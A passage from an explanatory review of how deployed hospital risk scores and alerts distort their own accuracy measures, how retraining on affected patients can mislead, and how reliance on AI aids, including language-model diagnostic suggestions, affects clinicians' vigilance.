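When a treatment helps everyone at least a little, the AUROC falls if doctors give it to high-risk patients. It rises if they reserve the treatment for patients with a good outlook, as they might when ventilators run short. Most hospital alerts direct help to high-risk patients, so a good alert should lose some accuracy once staff act on it. But a fall in AUROC doesn't show that an alert is helping, as the table's second row illustrates. If a ward that used to check every patient hourly now checks only flagged patients that often, its AUROC may also fall, because unflagged patients are coming to harm.

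Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined how often harm and a rising AUROC might occur together by calculating outcomes for a grid of invented populations. They varied the share of patients with the feature (20% or 50%), how strongly it predicted the outcome (odds ratios from 1.1 to 2.5), whether doctors had previously treated everyone or no one, and how well treatment worked in each group. Some models were harmful and self-fulfilling even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. In some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. This held even when the researchers kept only treatments that help on average.

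The experiment shows that the problem doesn't depend on bizarre assumptions. It can't show how common the problem is in hospitals, because the researchers chose the grid rather than sampling it from real wards. In every population, about 38% of untreated patients without the feature had the outcome, whereas sepsis occurred in 7% of stays at Michigan.

### Calibration before and after launch

Since the AUROC can mislead in either direction, an evaluator might turn to calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for treatment decisions. For each group of patients,

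change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment

where the change in treatment is 1 if the group gains the treatment, −1 if it loses it and 0 if nothing changes. If the model was calibrated before, its predicted risk equals the group's old outcome rate. If it is calibrated afterwards, the same prediction equals the new rate. The rate therefore hasn't changed, so one of the two terms on the right must be zero. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or they changed a treatment that has no effect on the outcome.

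Part of this holds well beyond the paper's simple setting. On the ward, the predicted risks add up to 100 events (30% of 200 patients plus 5% of 800). If the score is calibrated while it runs silently, about 100 events occur. If it is still calibrated once the alerts are on, and the mix of patients is the same, about 100 events occur again, so the alerts have averted none on balance. The same calculation works for a score with any number of levels. Steady calibration after launch, which a vendor might offer as proof of a score's value, is therefore evidence that the score prevented no events on balance.

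"Useless" is still too strong a word, because the theorem concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the radiotherapy centre had stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead. Survival would not have changed in either group, so the model would have stayed calibrated. Patients with slow-growing tumours would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that was not helping them, as the centre originally intended. Similarly, a ward score that prevented no events could still be well worth having if it let nurses safely stop waking low-risk patients at night for checks.

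Unlike the AUROC, calibration can show whether outcomes have improved or worsened. If the score gives flagged patients a 30% risk and 15% have the event, they are doing better than similar patients did before, and if 40% have it, they are doing worse. This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the score's effect, because other policies may have changed in the meantime or outcomes may have been improving anyway. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would prefer hospitals to choose at random which clinicians have access to a model.

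### How well the assumptions fit a hospital

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe their table as a way to look back at models that hospitals deployed without proper evaluation, and do not recommend it for assessing new ones. Even that use requires conditions that few wards meet.

The hardest requirement to satisfy is that doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Before a sepsis alert arrives, doctors already treat the patients they suspect of having sepsis. At Michigan, 660 of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged received timely antibiotics. Adding an alert to such care changes treatment for some flagged patients and not others, a case the table does not cover.

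Staff also do not follow a strict threshold. They act on some alerts and dismiss others, often for good reasons that are not in the record, such as how the patient looks. If they act mainly on correct alerts, the events they prevent are concentrated among patients the score had correctly identified. The paper leaves to future work both policies without a threshold and earlier treatment that varied between patients.

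Using a single yes-or-no feature is a smaller problem for the central point, because one example is enough to show that AUROC can rise while patients are harmed. It matters more for anyone who wants to use the table, because a real score has many levels and patients with the same score can respond very differently to treatment. Among the ward's 200 flagged patients, treatment might lower the risk from 30% to 20% for half and raise it from 30% to 40% for the other half. The group would still have 60 events, and neither the AUROC nor the calibration would show that staff had harmed anyone.

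The table is also based on the assumption that recorded outcomes are accurate. If the extra testing that flags prompt found 20 cases of mild sepsis that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, the ward would record 80 events among 200 flagged patients, giving a PPV of 40% and an AUROC of 0.77. The figures would be the same if staff had instead given up on flagged patients and harmed 20 of them.

For hospital alerts, though, the most serious limitation is that this setting assumes one group's care never changes. In practice, unflagged patients may get less attention once the alerts are on, because staff are busier or have become complacent. Suppose that treatment halves flagged patients' risk, as before, but unflagged patients' risk rises from 5% to 7% because nurses check them less. The ward has 86 events instead of 100, and the AUROC falls to about 0.58. If unflagged patients' risk rises to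 9% instead, the ward has 102 events, two more than without the alerts, and the AUROC falls to about 0.55. An evaluator who took a falling AUROC as a sign of benefit would approve of the alerts in both cases.

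## What happens when a score is retrained on patients it has affected

When a score in use becomes less accurate, the usual response is to retrain it by fitting the model again to more recent records. This works well if patients or their care have changed for reasons unrelated to the score, such as an ageing population or a new drug, because recent records reflect the new conditions. But if accuracy has fallen because staff are preventing the predicted events, a model fitted to the recent records will underestimate the risk for similar patients who go untreated.

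*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A doctor who sees a high score may prescribe statins, which lower the risk. If developers retrain the model on these patients' records, it will underestimate the risk for similar people. Doctors who trust the new score may then prescribe fewer statins, and the risk will rise again. The review *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "updating away useful signals".

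### Successive scores

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse the problem with a causal diagram. X stands for a patient's features and Y for the outcome:

before launch: X → Y

after launch: X → Y, and also X → score → treatment → Y

Developers fit the first score to records from before launch, so it estimates the risk under ordinary care. They fit the second to records from after launch, so it estimates the risk once doctors have seen the first score and acted on it. If the hospital then replaces the first score with the second, it removes the warnings that had kept the risk down. The paper calls this replacement "naive" updating.

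If one score gives a certain kind of patient a risk of ρ, the next score gives h(ρ), the risk that remains after doctors respond to ρ. Liley and colleagues assume that a higher score brings more treatment and that more treatment lowers the risk, so a higher score in one round produces a lower score in the next. If doctors respond mildly, successive scores swing above and below a single value and settle there. If a one-point rise in the score lowers the actual risk by a point or more around that value, the scores eventually alternate between two values.

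Both patterns can occur on the invented ward. Suppose the hospital retrains the score every year on that year's 1,000 patients. The 200 high-risk patients have a 30% risk under ordinary care, and the other 800 always have a 5% risk. In one version, staff treat patients whose score is above 20%, and treatment halves their risk. In the other, staff treat the 200 more intensively when their score is higher, so that h(ρ) = 30% − ρ/2.

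| | Threshold: predicted risk | Actual risk | Events on ward | Graded response: predicted risk | Actual risk | Events on ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30% | 15% | 70 | 30% | 15% | 70 |
| Year 2 | 15% | 30% | 100 | 15% | 22.5% | 85 |
| Year 3 | 30% | 15% | 70 | 22.5% | 18.8% | 78 |
| Year 4 | 15% | 30% | 100 | 18.8% | 20.6% | 81 |
| Long run | alternates | alternates | 70 or 100 | 20% | 20% | 80 |

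With the threshold, the first retraining lowers the high-risk patients' score to 15%. The alerts stop, staff go back to ordinary care and the event rate returns to 30%. The next retraining restores the 30% score and the alerts. The score is wrong every year, and high-risk patients admitted in the even years miss treatment that would have lowered their risk. A threshold of 10% would have avoided this, because a score of 15% would still have triggered treatment.

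With the graded response, the score settles at 20%, where it is perfectly calibrated. Yet the ward has 80 events a year, compared with 70 under the original, badly calibrated score. Staff do less work because they treat less intensively at 20% than at 30%, but nobody decided that the reduction in work justified ten more events. Liley and colleagues show that scores do not necessarily settle at the value that prevents the most harm for a given amount of treatment. They also construct a case in which developers' methods improve with each round of retraining while the scores perform worse in use.

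The model simplifies by assuming that each round uses only the latest records and that the effects of treatment have worn off before the next round starts. A hospital that pooled several years of records would see smaller swings, but its score would estimate the risk under a mixture of treatment and neglect that no patient will receive.

### Retraining on mistakes

In Liley's model, the problem arises because treatment works. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied what happens when clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model, and so change the outcomes in future data. According to Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, their study assumes that a prediction alters the outcome only when the prediction is wrong. Adam, Chang and colleagues found that if clinicians rely too heavily on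 such a model, retraining raises its false positive rate, the share of patients without the event whom it flags.

Retraining could reinforce a model's mistakes in end-of-life care. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die regardless of treatment, and doctors switch from curative to palliative care. The patient dies, so the prediction looks correct in the records. A model retrained on those records will predict death for more patients like this one, including some whom curative treatment would have saved.

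In Balcarcel and colleagues' ECMO example, the predicted chance of survival for stem-cell recipients falls from 9% to 0% once developers retrain the model on the deaths of those who went without ECMO. Retraining can therefore lower the predicted risk of patients whom staff treated successfully and raise that of patients they gave up on. The theorems in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* cover only a single deployment, before these effects compound.

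### The Mount Sinai simulation

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, estimated the size of these effects using records from about 130,000 intensive care admissions in Boston and New York. They simulated the doctors' responses. Where a model had correctly predicted a bad outcome, they changed a set share of the outcomes, from 5% to 75%, to good ones, as though staff had acted on the warning and prevented the harm. (Averting 10 of the ward's 60 correctly predicted events would be 17%.) They also assumed that staff neglected some patients whom the model had classified as low-risk, and that 1% of those who would otherwise have been fine came to harm.

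In the first scenario, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a mortality model on one period, simulated its use in the next and then retrained it, each time resetting the threshold to catch 90% of deaths. When only 5% of correct warnings averted a death, one retraining cut the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

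I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarises the later journal version, reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining. These are relative losses, so the 39% corresponds to the fall of 17 percentage points from 0.44 to 0.27. In the preprint, the figure closest to the 9% is the fall in AUROC.

The 39% should be treated with some caution because it comes from the lowest response rate, where one would expect the least damage. The averages over all the retrainings show a more plausible pattern, with specificity falling by 20% at that rate and by 31% when half of the correct warnings averted a death. The neglect assumption may also account for much of the loss at low response rates. On the invented ward, averting 5% of correctly predicted events would prevent three, while 1% neglect would add about eight among the 760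 unflagged patients who would otherwise have been fine. Deaths among patients who look healthy are hard to predict, and a model that must still catch 90% of all deaths has to flag many more people to find them. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining damaged the models even without neglect, but they left the altered outcomes in the records when they tested each retrained model. Some of the apparent loss may therefore be the distortion of accuracy figures described in the previous section.

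In the second scenario, a hospital uses a model that predicts acute kidney injury and later trains a new mortality model on its records. Preventing kidney injuries also prevents some deaths, so the first model has already changed the outcomes in those records. A hospital could easily overlook this because the mortality model is new. In the New York data, 404 of 1,074 deaths came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. When 5% of the kidney model's correct warnings worked, 18 of these deaths became survivals, and the mortality model's specificity was 8% lower than it would have been with unaffected records. When half of the correct warnings worked, 185 deaths became survivals and specificity was about 15% lower. The AUROC barely changed at the lower rate and fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at the higher one, so a developer who checked only the AUROC might not notice the loss of specificity.

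In the third scenario, the kidney and mortality models run at the same time. If staff act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction then rests on outdated readings. The models reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, with the largest loss when staff acted on 75% of correct predictions. This result follows almost directly from the researchers' decision to count every outdated prediction as invalid, whether or not it would have proved right. At the 75% rate, about 25% of the kidney predictions and 30% of the mortality predictions were outdated. The paper recommends recalculating every score after a change in treatment. A score that updates every 15 minutes, as Epic's did at Michigan, should avoid much of the problem if someone has taken new readings.

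### Separating the old score's effect

If a hospital knew which patients staff had treated because of the score, it could leave them out of the training data or mark them for the model. Vaid and colleagues recommend keeping such records and tested both methods, but neither fully solved the problem. The methods did not restore the lost specificity in the retraining scenario, and they made no noticeable difference at high response rates in the kidney injury scenario. Leaving out the treated patients removes many of the sickest, and bad outcomes are already rare in most hospital data. The high-risk patients who remain are those whose doctors disregarded the alert, often for good reason, so they are not typical of high-risk patients.

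This information is also hard to collect. Chislett and colleagues point out that most British health services lack the systems to record it, and that surgeons often could not say how much a risk score had influenced a decision to operate. Without such records, a cautious developer might have to discard the data on every patient the score had flagged.

The alternative is to estimate the old score's effect statistically and subtract it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, do this in two steps. They first estimate how much the treatment changes the outcome, and then how much more often patients receive it because of the score. Multiplying the two gives the change in the event rate that the score caused, and

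corrected PPV = observed PPV − (change in event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

On the ward, alerts lead staff to treat an extra 20% of patients, and treatment lowers those patients' risk by 15 percentage points, so the ward's event rate falls by 3 points. The observed PPV is 15%, and the corrected PPV is 15% + (3% ÷ 20%) = 30%, the same as when the score ran silently. A hospital that made this correction would see that the score had not deteriorated and did not need retraining.

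In simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. But the method depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is difficult to get from ordinary records because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. This pattern also makes treatment look like a cause of bad outcomes, so adding treatment to the model as another predictor can make the model worse. The method assumes one prediction per patient, and that the score changes care only through its alerts. If nurses check patients less often because no alert has fired, the correction will be wrong.

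Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, ideally trained on data from randomised trials. Few hospitals have such data for the decisions their alerts prompt. Liley and colleagues suggest, among other options, withholding the score for some patients so that their records stay unaffected by it.

### Evidence from real records

There is no known documented case of a hospital score getting worse because developers retrained it on patients it had affected. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proves that the more a model changes the data it learns from, the harder it is to generalise from those data. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate scores that hospitals update during use, and tests it on simulated patients. Ansari and colleagues used a published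 hospital model but simulated the extra treatment.

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose detecting a prediction's effect by assigning predictions at random and comparing outcomes. This would be the clearest test, but it would be unethical because doctors would receive made-up scores for real patients. The number of patients needed is manageable. By the researchers' formula, it would take at least 60 patients in each group to detect a fall in risk from 30% to 15%, and about 610 to detect a fall from 30% to 25%. The researchers tried the method on existing datasets to which they had added simulated effects.

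The closest real case is SPARRA, which estimates the risk that someone in Scotland will need an emergency hospital admission in the next year. General practitioners have been able to see its third version since about 2013. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, built from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when doctors could already act on the third. The fourth version had an AUROC of 0.80 on these records, against 0.78 for the third. If doctors had prevented some of the admissions that the third version predicted, those successes would have counted against it in this comparison.

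The researchers recognised that the new version might underestimate the risk of patients whom the old one had helped, and proposed giving doctors whichever of the two scores was higher. On the invented ward, this would keep the high-risk patients' scores at 30% and their alerts on every year. In Scotland, it slightly worsened AUROC and calibration. A patient whose risk had fallen for some other reason, such as a better drug, would also keep the old, higher score. It remains unknown how much the third version had altered the records, because it was available throughout Scotland and the researchers could not observe the health service without it.

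## The view that reliance weakens clinicians' own watch

Most patients on a ward never trigger an alert. Their safety depends on nurses and doctors noticing for themselves that something is wrong, and some critics of risk scores worry that staff notice less when they rely on the scores. These critics can accept that alerts help flagged patients, but they fear that unflagged patients come to more harm than before and that hospitals won't see this in the figures they usually track.

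### Complacency and automation bias

The concern comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines such as autopilots. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, which is checking less because a system is also monitoring, and automation bias, which is trusting the system over other evidence. Complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, as happens on most hospital ward shifts. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove complacency.

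Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by giving antibiotics to a flagged patient whose examination and blood tests point to something other than sepsis. A nurse makes an error of omission by blaming a patient's new confusion on a bad night's sleep because no alert has fired. On the invented ward, staff could make errors of commission with the 140 flagged patients who were not heading for an event, and errors of omission with the 40 unflagged patients who were.

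AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, explains in a brief for clinicians that people monitor a system especially poorly when it is highly reliable, because they rarely see it fail. It adds that automation bias is most likely under time pressure and heavy workloads, the same conditions that hospitals often buy these tools to relieve.

Daily experience gives staff more reason to trust the absence of an alert than an alert. On the invented ward, 70% of alerts are false, whereas 95% of unflagged patients never have the event. Even a poor score is usually right about unflagged patients, because most patients never have the event. The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan, yet about 95% of the stays it did not flag were free of sepsis. Staff could therefore grow tired of a score's alerts and still feel reassured when none fires.

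Alberdi (2009) argues that "complacency", which implies carelessness, is often the wrong explanation when people do worse with a computer aid. They may be making complicated decisions under uncertainty, in which their use of the aid depends on the case, their own skill and the aid's design. A nurse who leaves an unflagged patient because a flagged one needs her has not become careless. The unflagged patient faces the same extra risk as if she had, but reminding her to stay vigilant would not give her more time.

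### The cost of lost attention on the ward

If treatment halves flagged patients' risk, the invented ward's alerts avert 30 events, as long as unflagged patients' risk stays at 5%. The benefit shrinks quickly if that risk rises because staff check unflagged patients less.

| Unflagged patients' risk | Events among flagged | Events among unflagged | Events averted on balance | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
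| 5% | 30 | 40 | 30 | 15% | 43% |
| 7% | 30 | 56 | 14 | 15% | 35% |
| 8.75% | 30 | 70 | 0 | 15% | 30% |

PPV depends only on flagged patients, so it stays at 15% whether the alerts avert 30 events or none. Sensitivity does fall, but effective treatment had already lowered it from 60% to 43%. A hospital that saw it drop to 30% could not tell how much of the drop was due to effective treatment.

A small rise in risk does so much damage because unflagged patients outnumber flagged ones by four to one. The rise that cancels the benefit is

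break-even rise = flagged patients × fall in their risk ÷ unflagged patients

which here is 200 × 15 ÷ 800, or 3.75 percentage points. Under the more cautious assumption that the alerts avert only 10 events, a rise of 1.25 points is enough, taking unflagged patients' risk from 5% to 6.25%. That would be hard to spot. By the standard formula, a hospital would need about 5,300 unflagged patients before the launch and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

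It would also need to record events equally well in both periods. Staff who check patients less also order fewer tests, so some mild cases of sepsis would go unrecorded, and the recorded rate among unflagged patients could even fall. Deaths and transfers to intensive care are harder to miss, so they would be more reliable measures.

By this arithmetic, a small loss of attention would cancel the benefit, but that is not evidence that staff relax this much. Relaxing can add only as much harm as their own watch had been preventing. For unflagged patients' risk to reach 8.75%, staff must previously have been averting at least 30 events a year among those 800 patients without help from the score.

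### Effort and the quality of the machine

Economists have a different account of the same behaviour, in which people check less because a good machine makes checking less worthwhile. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, presents a simple model of a recruiter deciding whether to hire someone. A machine gives a signal s about the candidate's quality q, which is 1 for a good candidate and 0 for a poor one. The recruiter can rely on the signal, or can make an effort at cost C and be certain of the right answer. A correct decision is worth 1, so the recruiter makes the effort only if

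C ≤ P(q = 1 | s) ≤ 1 − C

When the probability is close to 0 or 1, the effort prevents too few mistakes to be worthwhile. A more precise machine gives more probabilities near 0 and 1, so the recruiter makes the effort less often. The machine is still sometimes wrong in those cases, and the recruiter no longer catches its mistakes. Dell'Acqua proves that combined decisions can therefore get worse as the machine improves, before getting better again as it approaches perfection. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who underrates the machine makes better decisions than one who judges it correctly.

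The model applies to the ward if a close check always reveals a coming event in time to prevent it, and if the nurse considers one check 8% as bad as one missed event. Under these assumptions, she checks every patient whose risk is above 8%.

| | Flagged patients' risk | Unflagged patients' risk | Patients checked | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | – | 10% (all patients) | 1,000 | 0 |
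| Weak score | 16% | 8.5% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Strong score | 30% | 5% | 200 | 40 |

The strong score predicts much better than the weak one, yet 40 more patients come to harm when the nurse uses it. She has not made a mistake by her own reckoning, because she considers checking all 1,000 patients as bad as 80 missed events (1,000 × 0.08), and checking only flagged patients as bad as 56 (16 for the checks, plus the 40 events she misses). Whether the hospital should agree depends on what she does with the time she saves. If she spends it on other patients who need her, the trade may be worthwhile, but if the hospital uses the score to justify employing fewer nurses, patients may get none of the benefit.

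The effect of a score on vigilance also depends heavily on how closely staff were watching before. Suppose a check is worthwhile only if a patient's risk is above 12%. Without a score, the nurse would check nobody, because every patient's risk is 10%. With the strong score she checks the 200 flagged patients and prevents 60 events, so the score has increased her vigilance. Dell'Acqua's result requires someone who was already making the effort and stops. There is less vigilance to lose on a ward where nobody has ever had time to examine every patient closely. The result is also starker than it would be in practice because it assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, although Dell'Acqua expects the same tension to remain without that assumption.

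He tested the theory on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a post that required mathematics. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect predictor, an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no AI, and told those who had a tool how accurate it was.

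Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, followed its recommendations more often, and made slightly worse decisions. But recruiters with AI of any quality decided better on average than those with none, and the difference in decision quality between the two imperfect AIs was statistically significant only on a scale that factored in the recruiters' confidence.

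Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right about 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more hopeful about the findings on time and effort. He also notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "well" and "some", so the wording could have caused the effect. The most serious problem for the theory is that recruiters with the better AI overruled it too often, even though they made less effort. The AI would have scored 85% if they had simply followed it.

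Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same combination in a larger experiment. They paid people recruited online to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed them an AI's estimate only some of the time. When participants saw the estimate, the share who consulted an outside source fell from 69% to 63%, the share who clicked on a search link from 42% to 37%, and the time spent on a statement from about 48 seconds to 45. They cut back when the AI was confident, as the model predicts. On a ward, the nearest equivalent to a confident estimate is a very low score.

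The reduced effort did little harm. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3% when participants saw the AI's estimates, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that putting in less effort made participants' own information only slightly less precise. Overconfidence did more harm, because participants gave their own judgement too much weight when the AI was confident and right.

A person's lost effort matters only if they had something to add to the AI's judgment. The researchers estimated that if the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the AI in their experiment, the best combination of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. Clinicians have more to add than online fact-checkers because they can see that a patient looks grey or has stopped making sense, which the record may not show, so their inattention could do more harm.

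### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The best-known experiments on automation bias in medicine come from radiology, because researchers can show many readers the same images and control what the computer suggests. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these ratings wrong.

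Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

These falls overstate the harm. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the study did not compare the radiologists' performance with and without AI, so the 80% includes any help from correct suggestions. If an inexperienced reader would have scored 60% alone, a correct suggestion would have added 20 points and a wrong one would have taken away 40. The error rate was also very high, at nearly one suggestion in four. Using the figures for inexperienced readers, average accuracy would be about 66% at that error rate and 77% if only one suggestion in twenty were wrong. But readers might defer even more to a system that was so rarely wrong.

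Accepting a wrong rating is mainly an error of commission, and it doesn't show whether the reader looked less carefully. In an announcement by RSNA (2023), the radiological society that published the study, Dratsch said his team hoped to use eye-tracking to understand how radiologists reach decisions with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment of this kind. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

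This is the nearest thing to a direct measurement of how much attention clinicians give to cases that an AI has called normal, and it supports the critics' account better than the BI-RADS experiment does. A woman whose cancer the AI has missed is in much the same position as an unflagged patient who is about to develop sepsis. The usual suggestion is to lower the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers, but on a ward this would cause more false alarms and so more alert fatigue.

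Radiologists in an experiment know that nobody's treatment depends on their answers, and these experiments usually include far more cancers than a real screening clinic would see. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes MASAI, a large Swedish trial conducted in real screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. It deliberately reduced the attention given to low-risk women in the AI group by having a single radiologist read most of the mammograms that the system rated as low-risk. The reading workload in that group fell by 44%.

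Those women did not appear to be worse off for it. Radiologists in the AI group detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The most relevant measure here is the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and include those the readers missed. That rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Its AI system also sorted women well, and a radiologist still looked at every image. A hospital can't assume the same result from a sepsis score if 40% of events occur in patients the score doesn't flag and nobody has decided how much attention those patients should continue to get.

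### Wrong advice from language models

In several recent experiments, researchers gave doctors mistaken diagnoses from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models suggest a diagnosis, whereas a risk score gives a number, so the experiments are more relevant to how doctors treat flagged patients than to how closely they watch the others. They still help distinguish mistakes doctors make by deferring to the AI from mistakes they would have made anyway.

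Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with GPT-4's answer, given as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors. When the first diagnosis on the ranked list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. They matched wrong answers in the other two formats about 25% to 31% of the time. Step-by-step explanations raised overall accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with no help.

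If the way a system presents its advice makes this much difference, automation bias depends partly on design. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always on the same ones. Differences in which cases it got wrong may explain some of the gap, since radiologists working alone would also be drawn to some wrong answers.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, addressed this problem by hiding an AI assistant's suggestions from doctors in about half of consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the assistant listened to all of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could not. Well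 over half of the apparent deference was therefore agreement that would have occurred anyway. The 17-point difference could have arisen by chance (P = .09).

With the assistant, doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it. Consultations also took about 11% longer with the assistant, so the doctors were not using it to save effort. However, the company that makes the assistant employed one of the researchers, and the doctors without it had to work without any reference material.

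Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 physicians diagnose five cases each on their own, then showed them a model's ten suggestions, followed by its reasoning. Less experienced doctors became more accurate with this help, but specialists did not improve significantly. When the model had missed the right diagnosis, doctors often did no better than before and sometimes did worse. Because every doctor answered first without help and there was no control group, the study can't separate the model's influence from the effect of thinking about a case again.

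Training may not solve the problem. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even physicians who had been trained to use AI critically. But he describes the evidence of harm from reliance as signals from single or limited studies, too weak to show how large the effects are or how long they last. Doctors can also rely on a model too little. In another trial he reviews, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

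### Skill after routine use

A doctor who relies on a machine for long enough may become worse at working without it. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses confidence or proficiency in reading scans unaided. This differs from complacency because switching the machine off would not restore the doctor's performance.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Software can now mark possible adenomas on the screen during the examination. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A 2025 study compared examinations done without the software before and after doctors began using it routinely. According to Sánchez, the detection rate in these unassisted examinations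 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

If that fall reflects lost skill, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would once have found them unaided. Complacency in the moment can't explain the fall, since the doctors knew the software was off. But the study compared two periods without a control group, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain it. Doctors may also have used the software more for some kinds of patient than others, which would have changed the mix of patients examined without it. The result also doesn't mean that patients were worse off overall, because doctors who have the software will normally use it.

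On a ward, lost skill would matter most when the score is unavailable. Staff at the hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis model during the COVID-19 pandemic had to rely on their own judgement. Lost skill would also matter every day for the patients the score misses. But a sepsis alert replaces less of a nurse's work than polyp-finding software does of an endoscopist's. Nurses still take patients' pulse, temperature and blood pressure and talk to them, so they get regular practice at recognising illness whether or not an alert fires.

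### Direct evidence on unflagged ward patients

No known study measures whether hospital staff check unflagged patients less after a risk score goes live, or whether those patients do worse as a result. This objection to the scores therefore depends on inference from other work.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare between 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans, and only 20 concerned screening and triage, the category closest to ward alerts. Most measured short-term performance on a task. Four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions judged effectiveness by patient outcomes. One sepsis study tracked deaths, but its other measures included how often staff acted on alerts and started the treatment protocol, which give little information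 about patients who had no alert.

The reading experiments could overstate or understate the danger on a ward. They may overstate it because a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion has usually finished with the case, whereas ward staff see the same patient many times a day and can correct an early mistake. Nurses also take vital signs on a schedule, so patients get a minimum level of attention whatever their score. But the experiments may understate the danger because most gave readers one case at a time in quiet conditions, while complacency affects people who have too much to do. Readers also had to open every image, whereas a busy nurse doesn't have to think again about a patient who has not triggered an alert.

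The Michigan figures for the Epic Sepsis Model at least show how much staff vigilance achieved when clinicians were not acting on the alerts. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, about 60%, or roughly 1,025, still received timely antibiotics because staff noticed they were ill. If live alerts had led staff to promptly treat all 183 flagged patients who had gone without timely antibiotics, but reliance on the score had cut the 60% to 49%, about as many patients would have lost prompt treatment as gained it.

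## The view that directing attention is itself the benefit

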